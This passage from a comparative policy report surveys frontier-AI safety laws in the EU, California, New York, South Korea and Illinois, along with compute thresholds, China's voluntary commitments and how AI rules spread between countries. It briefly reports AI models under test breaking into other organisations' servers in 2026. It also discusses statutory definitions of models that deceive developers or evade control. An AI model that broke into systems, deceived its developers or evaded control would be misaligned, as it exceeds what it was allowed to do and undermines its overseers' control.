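The formal rescission has taken much longer. In 2026 the government's regulatory agenda still listed the rescission as a future project, according to *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*, an article on the trade site BTW Media. The control on weights therefore seems to have stayed in the regulations, though it has probably never stopped an export.

Commerce drafted a replacement that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, but withdrew it on 13 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration (Freifeld, 2026). The older chip controls still apply. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 licence requirements cover companies headquartered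 in China, including their branches in other countries.

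## The first binding safety duties for frontier models

Most of the rules described so far address harms that software was already causing, such as unfair scoring, fake videos and false statements about people. Newer duties address much larger harms that the most capable models might cause by helping someone make a weapon, attacking computer networks or acting outside their developer's control. China's licensing test for chatbots omits these risks. Biden's order required developers to report on them, but that requirement lasted less than a year.

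The EU was the first to adopt lasting duties on severe risks, in 2024, and the first to apply them, on 2 August 2025. South Korea and California came next. Korea's law dates from 21 January 2025, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, but California's duties took effect three weeks before Korea's. Korean officials called their frontier duties a world first, which is true only if the EU is excluded because it is not a country. Jie contrasts Korea's technical threshold with the EU's regulation by application, but overlooks the compute threshold in the EU's Act.

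| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | South Korea AI Basic Act | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | June 2024 | September 2025 | January 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| Applies from | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | above 10^25 operations | above 10^26 | 10^26 or more, plus two other tests | above 10^26 |
| Main duty | test the model, reduce its risks, secure it | publish a safety framework and follow it | assess and reduce risks, send results to the ministry | publish a safety framework and follow it |
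| Incident reports | "without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | no deadline in the act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | 30 million won (about $20,300) | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcement | requests for information since August 2026 | no known penalty | grace period of at least a year | not yet in force |

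### The EU's systemic-risk tier

The AI Act has an upper tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights that can spread through the many products built on one model. Article 51 presumes this risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users.

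Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents without undue delay, and to protect the model and its hardware against theft. These duties fill less than a page, and the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties applied.

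Companies choose whether to sign the Code. A signatory can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, while any other developer has to convince the AI Office by other means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

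1. It writes a safety and security framework that sorts each risk into tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and decides which tiers it would not accept.
2. It tests the model against the tiers, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
3. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable after its safeguards, with a margin for error.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

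Each company defines its own risk tiers, so the AI Office's main leverage is its power to reject a framework as inadequate. The Code also specifies what "without undue delay" means for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

### California's second attempt

Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down, undergo yearly outside audits, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* includes strict liability among the bill's provisions, but the final text required reasonable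 care, a lighter standard.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose final report came out in June 2025 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around that report in July. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, adopts the report's motto, "trust, but verify".

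The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version would have required third-party audits from 2030 and set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths, according to another analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

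The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies mainly to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles a model that gets around oversight. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally.

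The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

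Companies below the revenue threshold must also publish a basic report with each frontier model and report incidents. But the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that breaks these duties doesn't risk the $1 million penalty.

The law's most unusual feature is that the state attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer for violating its own published framework, which makes voluntary promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the allegation. The duty is limited because each developer decides how much to promise and can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers therefore have an incentive to make vague promises unless investors, customers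 or the press punish them for it.

SB 53's reporting duty has already missed a serious case, the break-in by an OpenAI model under test in the summer of 2026, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the deception and materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody can therefore fall outside every category. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly and included a model acting without a user's request, if this raised the risk of critical harm. That gives some support to Wiener, who told Pho that Newsom's choice of the narrower law was a mistake. The EU's Code is also broader than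 SB 53, with a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. They note that California still has to settle basic matters, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Their judgement deserves weight because they know the law closely, but some of them have moved into jobs it affects. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

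### New York, then Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. SB 53 still became the first American state law on frontier model safety, because Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the RAISE Act until December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that she signed the June text on the understanding that lawmakers would replace much of it in the new year.

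The legislature passed the amendments to New York's RAISE Act, and Governor Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), they removed the yearly independent audit, the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the special protection for whistleblowers, which California's law has. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

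New York's law kept some provisions that California's lacks. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns it and paying a share of the regulator's costs. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which may matter more than the other differences, since California's law gives its administering agency no comparable general power. These provisions take effect on 1 January 2027.

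Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third state law on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that lawmakers modelled it on the laws of California and New York. It goes further than both by requiring yearly independent audits in addition to safety frameworks, according to *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (ABC7 Chicago, 2026). An audit requirement had failed to become law twice in California, in SB 1047 and in an early version of SB 53, and once in New York. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and approves of that as a starting point.

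### South Korea's narrow duty

Article 32 of Korea's AI Basic Act left the threshold for its safety duties to a presidential decree. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the decree covers systems that were trained with 10^26 operations or more, use cutting-edge technology, and are likely to have a broad and significant impact on fundamental rights. Digital Today confirms that a system must meet all three criteria. The provider of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system, and send the results to the science ministry. Article 32 does not require the provider to publish them.

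In January 2026 the ministry believed that no model anywhere met the criteria, Jie reported. Compute alone can hardly be the reason, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had already estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took several times 10^26 operations. Either the ministry thought such models failed one of the other tests, or it did not accept outside estimates.

The sanctions are also weak. The ministry can fine a company only for ignoring an order to correct a fault, and California's maximum fine is about fifty times Korea's. During the grace period, the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as loss of life. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". In August 2026 the ministry's notice on how to carry out the safety duty was still a draft, and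 the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the ministry to wait until work on revising the act was finished. The Korean government says the duty applied to nobody when it took effect.

### Where the number 10^26 came from

The wording of the American compute threshold has barely changed since Biden's order of October 2023, which covered models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047 repeated that wording and added a cost test. SB 53 kept the wording but dropped the cost test, and the amended RAISE Act also uses the wording.

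| Date | Text | Threshold in operations | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's order | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | none |
| December 2023 | EU deal on the AI Act | 10^25 | Commission can also designate models |
| August 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | 10^26 | training cost above $100 million |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed | 10^26 | compute cost above $100 million, or distilled from such a model |
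| September 2025 | SB 53 | 10^26, including later training | heavier duties above $500 million revenue |
| January 2026 | Korean decree in force | 10^26 | advanced technology and broad impact on rights |
| March 2026 | RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26, including later training | heavier duties above $500 million revenue |

New York seems to have borrowed from California twice. The RAISE Act of June 2025 shares its $100 million test, its 72-hour deadline and the terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol" with SB 1047, the California bill Newsom had vetoed. The amended version follows SB 53, and the preamble of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also resembles California's. California's finding begins by declaring that the state "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation", and New York's makes the same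 claim about New York. Although wildfires are a bigger problem in California, New York's finding also repeats the example of AI helping with "wildfire forecasting and prevention".

Korea's compute threshold matches the American one, but its decree counts "cumulative" compute, as the EU's AI Act does. The Korean law itself predates SB 53, so SB 53 cannot have inspired it. NYCU, a university in Taiwan, likened the scope of Article 32 to that of SB 1047. The comparison is fair, but it does not prove that Korean drafters used the Californian bill.

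The EU set its threshold at a tenth of the American one. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which would put it above the EU threshold. Only its successors would reach the American one.

Biden's threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data. None of the four laws in the first table has an equivalent. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only models trained on a broad data set for general use, so they exclude a specialised model that designs proteins, even if weapons experts are worried about it.

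### From company policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first well-known frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic committed that if tests showed a model had reached a new level of capability, it would put matching protections in place before going further. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, under which it rated models' risk from low to critical on cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. Google DeepMind published its version in May 2024, just before a summit in Seoul.

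At that summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the large American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No regulator could enforce these commitments, and some companies published their frameworks late or only in outline.

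The Code of Practice adopted most of the Seoul structure, including thresholds, safeguards tied to them, and a decision on whether to proceed. SB 53 refers to the same history in its findings, which state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frontier AI frameworks as best practice, and that some of them reported too little. New York's findings make the same point.

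Comparing the commitments shows what each step kept:

- Seoul asked companies to set out thresholds for intolerable risk. SB 53 asks a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.
- Seoul's companies promised to stop if they could not make a model safe enough. The Code requires a similar decision. SB 53 asks only how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy, so any duty to stop has to come from the company's own text.
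- Seoul asked for outside evaluation "as appropriate". The Code normally expects it, and SB 53 asks the company to describe its approach to it.

Korea's Article 32 also uses the verbs of the Seoul summit, requiring developers to "identify" and "assess" risks across a system's life. Those verbs are standard in risk management, so the match is weak evidence of influence, although the Korean government hosted the summit seven months before parliament passed the act. Korean officials do study the European version. *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, a guide by 최, 송 and colleagues from South Korea's AI Safety Institute, translates and explains the Code.

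The four laws added a regulator to the company policies but largely left the level of acceptable risk where the companies had set it.

### A model with 5 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a company with a yearly revenue of $2 billion trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations and releases it worldwide in December 2026.

5 × 10^25 ÷ 10^25 = 5, so it is at five times the EU's line

5 × 10^25 ÷ 10^26 = 0.5, so it is at half the American and Korean line

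In the EU, the company must notify the Commission, test the model for severe risks, reduce those risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. If it has signed the Code, it also needs a framework and a model report. The fine for ignoring these duties could reach 3 per cent of its turnover, or $60 million in this case.

SB 53 and Korea's Article 32 do not cover a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and the RAISE Act will not cover it when it takes effect in January. Biden's reporting duty would not have covered it either, had it survived. In China, the model's size makes no difference, and the company would need to pass the ordinary security assessment before offering it to the public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, falls within this range. Because it was on the EU market before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply with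 the EU's rules.

A model can become subject to California's SB 53 after release, because the law counts compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 6 × 10^25 to teach it to reason, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. That exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26, so its duties apply to the new version.

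### China's voluntary route

China imposes no binding duty of this kind on developers, but it has non-binding texts on the same risks. In September 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Alongside many more ordinary risks, the framework warned that future systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and compete with people for control. Version 2.0, published a year later, covered the misuse of AI for weapons and the loss of human control at greater length, and added a principle on preventing loss of control. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. The commitments cover dedicated safety teams, red-teaming and research on frontier risks, much like the promises AI companies made to the Biden administration in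 2023. No regulator can fine a company for breaking the Chinese commitments.

Official language has since become stronger. In November 2026 an essay in the party journal *Qiushi* warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest wording on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not bind developers, but party texts have come before binding rules in China. The 2020 outline called for measures on recommendation algorithms eight months before the CAC's draft.

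The CAC can already keep a chatbot off the market, which is a stronger power than any in SB 53, but it does not fully replace a separate frontier law because some of these risks arise before release. China's generative AI measures exempt research and in-house use, and the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during testing. California at least requires summaries of risk from internal use.

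### Whether compute thresholds go out of date

Critics of compute thresholds argue that operations measure what goes into a model, not what it can do. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. Three years contain four and a half such periods:

2^4.5 ≈ 23, and 10^26 ÷ 23 ≈ 4 × 10^24

On that rough estimate, a developer in late 2026 could match a late-2023 model trained with 10^26 operations and stay below even the EU's threshold. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain to build rules on. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticizes the Korean act for its "blunt regulatory triggers", among other things. Developers can also distil a large model by training a small one on its answers. The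 original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the amendments removed them.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Models near the threshold would have to file the same reports as the best models of that year, which may be far more capable.

Defenders such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute governance, reply that a threshold is a first filter. It picks out the models that need a closer look, and later tests measure the danger. A developer can also apply it before training starts, which is why Biden's order used one. Under SB 53, when California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could check. The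 secret tests in Trump's order of June 2026 make coverage harder to predict and to check.

The other reply is that governments can change the number, though some can do so more easily than others. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new act of Parliament and Council, and the Korean government can amend its decree. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass another law to act on them. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

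Of the four, the EU's design best handles a dangerous model trained with little compute, because the Commission can designate it individually. But officials must first learn that the model exists and what it can do, without the notification that crossing the compute threshold would have triggered.

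## Which rules were copied, and how one can tell

China opened its algorithm registry to the public 44 years after a French law called for a public list of automated processing. Nobody has shown that a Chinese official looked at the French list, so the earlier date shows only that influence was possible. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of research on how norms and policies cross borders, reports a consensus that diffusion results from interdependence, meaning that one government acts partly because of what another has done. By that standard, a government that would have written the same rule anyway has not copied it.

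### Three tests and their rivals

Three tests help to separate copying from coincidence.

- **Order in time.** The supposed source must have been public when the later drafters were writing. The date that counts is the proposal, since drafters can borrow from a bill that never becomes law.
- **Specific shared details.** The two texts must share something that drafters would be unlikely to hit on separately, such as an odd phrase or an unusual list. The idea that riskier systems deserve stricter rules is too general to count.
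- **Documented contact.** Someone who took part, or a record from the time, must show that the drafters knew the earlier text.

Two rules can pass the first two tests without one being a copy of the other, because both may have borrowed from a third text. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The revised definition describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The EU definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, uses almost the same words. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, lawmakers wanted it closely aligned with the work of international organisations. Colorado's 2024 act lists the same four outputs in alphabetical order, and its drafters could have taken them from the OECD rather than from the EU Act.

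Small differences in wording sometimes show which text a definition was copied from. The Korean definition, in CSET's translation, leaves out "content" and refers to the "real and virtual environment", as the OECD's first definition did in 2019. It also includes inference and adaptability, which the OECD added in 2023, so the Korean drafters probably used both versions. Vietnam's law mentions autonomy and adaptation before objectives. The OECD puts autonomy and adaptation in a separate sentence at the end, while the EU moved them to the front, which suggests that Vietnam's drafters followed the EU's definition.

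Separate reactions to the same event can also look like copying. Italy's demands to OpenAI and China's draft on generative AI, both reactions to ChatGPT, came out on the same day in April 2023, so neither regulator had time to copy the other. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) suggests that similarities may also arise because governments face similar administrative problems and have a limited vocabulary for describing AI systems.

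### Why governments copy

Political scientists usually distinguish four mechanisms by which policies spread between governments. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tested them on three kinds of antismoking rule in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

- **Learning:** officials judge whether a policy has worked elsewhere. The authors expected a city to act more often once many other cities in its state had done so.
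- **Economic competition:** officials consider how their neighbours' choices affect local business. A city may avoid a smoking ban if diners can drive to the next town, but may welcome a rule that makes standards uniform.
- **Imitation:** officials copy a government they admire in order to resemble it. The authors expected a city to follow its nearest larger neighbour.
- **Coercion:** a more powerful government forces the choice, for instance when a state forbids its cities to pass stricter laws. Between countries, the usual tools are trade measures and sanctions.

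Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after watching someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. They found evidence for all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded soonest, and larger cities were better at learning and less likely to imitate. They also warn that the categories overlap in practice, since other governments can learn from a neighbour's ban that also changes the competition they face.

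Their measure of learning assumes that a widely adopted policy has succeeded, which was reasonable for smoking rules because cities seldom repealed them. It is a poor assumption for AI laws, since Colorado replaced its 2024 act before it applied and the EU postponed its high-risk duties. No company had yet had to meet those EU duties when Vietnam passed its law in December 2025, so Vietnamese lawmakers could study the EU's text but not its results.

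### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect, a term from the law professor Anu Bradford, has two forms. In the de facto form, companies that must follow EU rules in Europe choose to follow them everywhere. In the de jure form, other governments write similar rules into their own law.

The de facto form depends on the cost of running two versions of a product. Suppose a company sells software that scores job interviews. Maintaining a separate non-EU version would cost €4 million a year, while selling the EU version everywhere would cost €3 million (€1 million in extra checks and €2 million in lost sales outside Europe). The company would therefore sell the EU version worldwide. If it could detect customers' locations and switch off the European features elsewhere for €100,000 a year, the effect would disappear.

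Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, forecast that both companies and governments would spread parts of the draft AI Act beyond the EU. They estimated that the Act's high-risk requirements would cover 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They expected companies to apply these requirements abroad, most likely to medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal technology. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring, because its markets are more regional. Among governments, they thought the EU's major trading partners were especially likely to copy the rules, and China more likely than the United States because it had often adopted EU-inspired laws.

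Nobody can yet test the main de facto forecast, that companies will apply the EU's rules outside Europe too, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Early signs from online services are unfavorable, since two companies found it easy enough to treat Europe separately. OpenAI offered its 2023 form for keeping chats out of training to users in Europe, and in 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

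The forecast about other governments has been more accurate, though less so about which ones would follow the EU. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed laws with clear European features. China has passed no general AI law, and Colorado came closer to the EU model than China did but then moved away from it. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because the US would probably not legislate more strictly than the EU. They were right about Congress, but they were asking about the spread of strict rules, and competition can also lead governments to decide against having any.

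### Risk tiers in six laws and bills

The EU Act sorts AI systems by risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) lists four levels: prohibited, high risk, limited risk and minimal risk. Five other jurisdictions have passed or tried to pass laws with comparable categories.

| Law or bill | Adopted | Applied | Categories | Banned uses |
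|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | in stages, 2025 to 2028 | prohibited, high, limited, minimal | nine |
| Colorado, first act | May 2024 | never | high-risk | none |
| South Korea | January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | high-impact, generative, high-performance | none |
| Kazakhstan | November 2025 | 18 January 2026 | high, medium, minimal | seven |
| Vietnam | December 2025 | 1 March 2026 | high, medium, low | several, mostly deception and exploitation |
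| Brazil | Senate only, December 2024 | not yet | excessive, high | yes |

Kazakhstan's law borrows the most literally. EY (2025) reports that the president signed it on 17 November 2025 and that it was due to take effect on 18 January 2026, four days before South Korea's. Kazakhstan is therefore another rival to South Korea's claim to have put the first complete framework into force.

Five of the seven bans in Article 17 of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) have counterparts in the EU list: manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, sorting people by biometric data, and reading emotions. In English, the Kazakh ban on social scoring shares thirteen consecutive words with the EU ban, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it: "over a certain period of time based on their social behaviour or known". An article by lawyers, Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan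 “On Artificial Intelligence”*, confirms that the draft was based partly on the EU Act.

Kazakhstan left out the EU's limits on live facial recognition by police, predicting crime from a person's profile, and scraping faces from the internet. Its ban on social scoring allows any exception provided for in another law. It permits emotion recognition with consent, whereas the EU prohibits it in workplaces and schools even when people consent.

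The Kazakh risk tiers have familiar names but also differ from the EU's, because they depend on what would happen if the system failed or stopped. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected older applicants could rank as minimal risk, since few people would suffer if it went offline. The EU would class it as high-risk because of the decisions it makes. Kazakhstan also has a second scale, absent from the EU Act, for how far a person can correct or cancel a system's decisions.

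**Vietnam** passes all three tests for borrowing from both the EU and South Korea. The state news agency's report, VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says the draft drew on EU and Korean models for its safeguards and resembled Japan in its support for industry. The Korean act defines artificial intelligence as carrying out human mental abilities electronically, and its examples are "learning, reasoning, perception, judgment, and understanding of language". The Vietnamese law, in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), names the same five abilities in the same order. Five items can be arranged in

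5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120

ways, so two drafters who had settled on these five and ordered them at random would agree once in 120 times. Drafters don't order lists at random, and "learning" is a natural start, but the choice of items matches too. A Vietnamese legal site, Pháp luật và Phát triển, has published an account of the Korean definitions, which shows that Vietnamese lawyers were reading them.

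Most of the rest of Vietnam's law comes from the EU. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes much of the law's conceptual content as "lifted" from the EU Act. The medium tier, which covers systems that might confuse people about whether they are dealing with AI, roughly matches the EU's limited-risk tier. However, Vietnam did not adopt the EU's bans on social scoring or emotion recognition, and it lets the prime minister update the list of high-risk systems without a new law.

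The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) cautions that the Vietnamese text has many discrepancies and vague points that the government still has to clarify. It reports that most AI systems already in use have until 1 March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until 1 September. Vietnam's version of the high-risk duties should therefore apply to existing systems before the EU's own version applies to anyone.

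It is harder to tell how much **South Korea** copied. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*, the National Assembly debated and merged 19 bills over four years. Counting back from the December 2024 vote, that work began some months before the Commission's April 2021 proposal, so the EU did not give Korea the idea of an AI law. The EU could still have shaped the act's categories. Andrews, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, sees some EU influence in how the act classifies risk and handles oversight, records and transparency. MLex's *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one* describes the legislative process as partly inspired by the EU's.

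The Korean list of "high-impact" uses covers much of the EU's high-risk list, including loans, hiring, student assessment, water supply and police biometrics. It also names nuclear facilities, which the EU list does not. The term "high-impact" may come from Canada, as NYCU points out that the Canadian bill C-27 also regulated "high-impact" systems. That bill died in January 2025 without becoming law. The Korean duties cover similar subjects to the EU's but are less strict. Cooley (2026) explains that operators must provide a meaningful explanation of results and a mechanism for human intervention, but need only make efforts to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

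**Brazil's** bill, PL 2338/2023, matches an earlier version of the EU's list of banned practices. When a senator introduced it in May 2023, the bill banned subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by public authorities, and restricted remote biometric identification in public places. The Commission's 2021 list covered the same four subjects, before Parliament and Council lengthened it. The jurists who drafted the bill had surveyed AI regulation across the OECD's members, so they certainly knew the Commission's proposal.

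The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024, but the bill has since stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that the Chamber's president said in June 2026 that a vote depended on agreement with the Senate. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) later reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections, while companies already faced strict AI rules from the electoral court. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November. According to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026), it would also make AI developers pay copyright holders. The EU Act contains no such duty.

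**Colorado** is the weakest match and the only one to have retreated from its rules. Its 2024 act covered "high-risk" systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, schooling, loan, home, insurance, health care or legal services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers had to assess each system's impact every year and let people appeal to a human. The "high-risk" label and the division between developer and deployer look European. But the text closely follows a failed Connecticut bill from the same spring, which that state's governor opposed, and "consequential decision" was already common in American bills. If the EU influenced Colorado, it probably did so through lawmakers in other states.

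Governor Polis signed the act with public reservations, and the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 before repealing it. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the new compliance date. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its outcomes. The new act replaces the term "high-risk AI system" with "automated decision-making technology", the term used in California's privacy rules. Both sets of rules take effect on the same day, although Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that they differ widely in scope.

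The details are still in dispute. The state published draft rules on 6 October, and its attorney general promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months to comply. Crenshaw (2026) also complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft differs needlessly from similar federal and state frameworks. Companies that operate in many states want the same rules in each, so their lobbying can lead a state to copy another's law even if no official admires it.

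### Counting shared words

Researchers can measure how similar texts are, but the available studies do not compare one country's AI law with another's. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compared states' advice to American schools. For each pair of documents, it counted exact shared phrases of 5, 8 and 10 words, then sentences that a language model rated at least 0.80, 0.90 or 0.98 similar in meaning. Utah and West Virginia shared passages with a template from TeachAI, an education coalition, so some of the similarity between the states came from a common source. According to the paper, the counts do not show who influenced whom.

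The phrase count is easy to try on the social scoring ban. A run of *n* shared words contains *n* − *k* + 1 overlapping phrases of *k* words, so the thirteen words that Kazakhstan shares with the EU contain

13 − 5 + 1 = 9 phrases of five words

13 − 10 + 1 = 4 phrases of ten words

Two texts written independently would rarely share a ten-word phrase, but translation can hide copying. In English, the Korean and Vietnamese definitions of AI share one five-word phrase and none of eight words, although Vietnam almost certainly borrowed from Korea. Two translators working separately can word a copied sentence differently. A translator who knows the EU Act may also reuse its English for the Kazakh law, which makes the two laws look more alike than they are. A reliable count of shared phrases would have to compare the originals, which nobody can do word for word across languages.

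A second method avoids exact wording. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists *A* and *B* by the angle between them:

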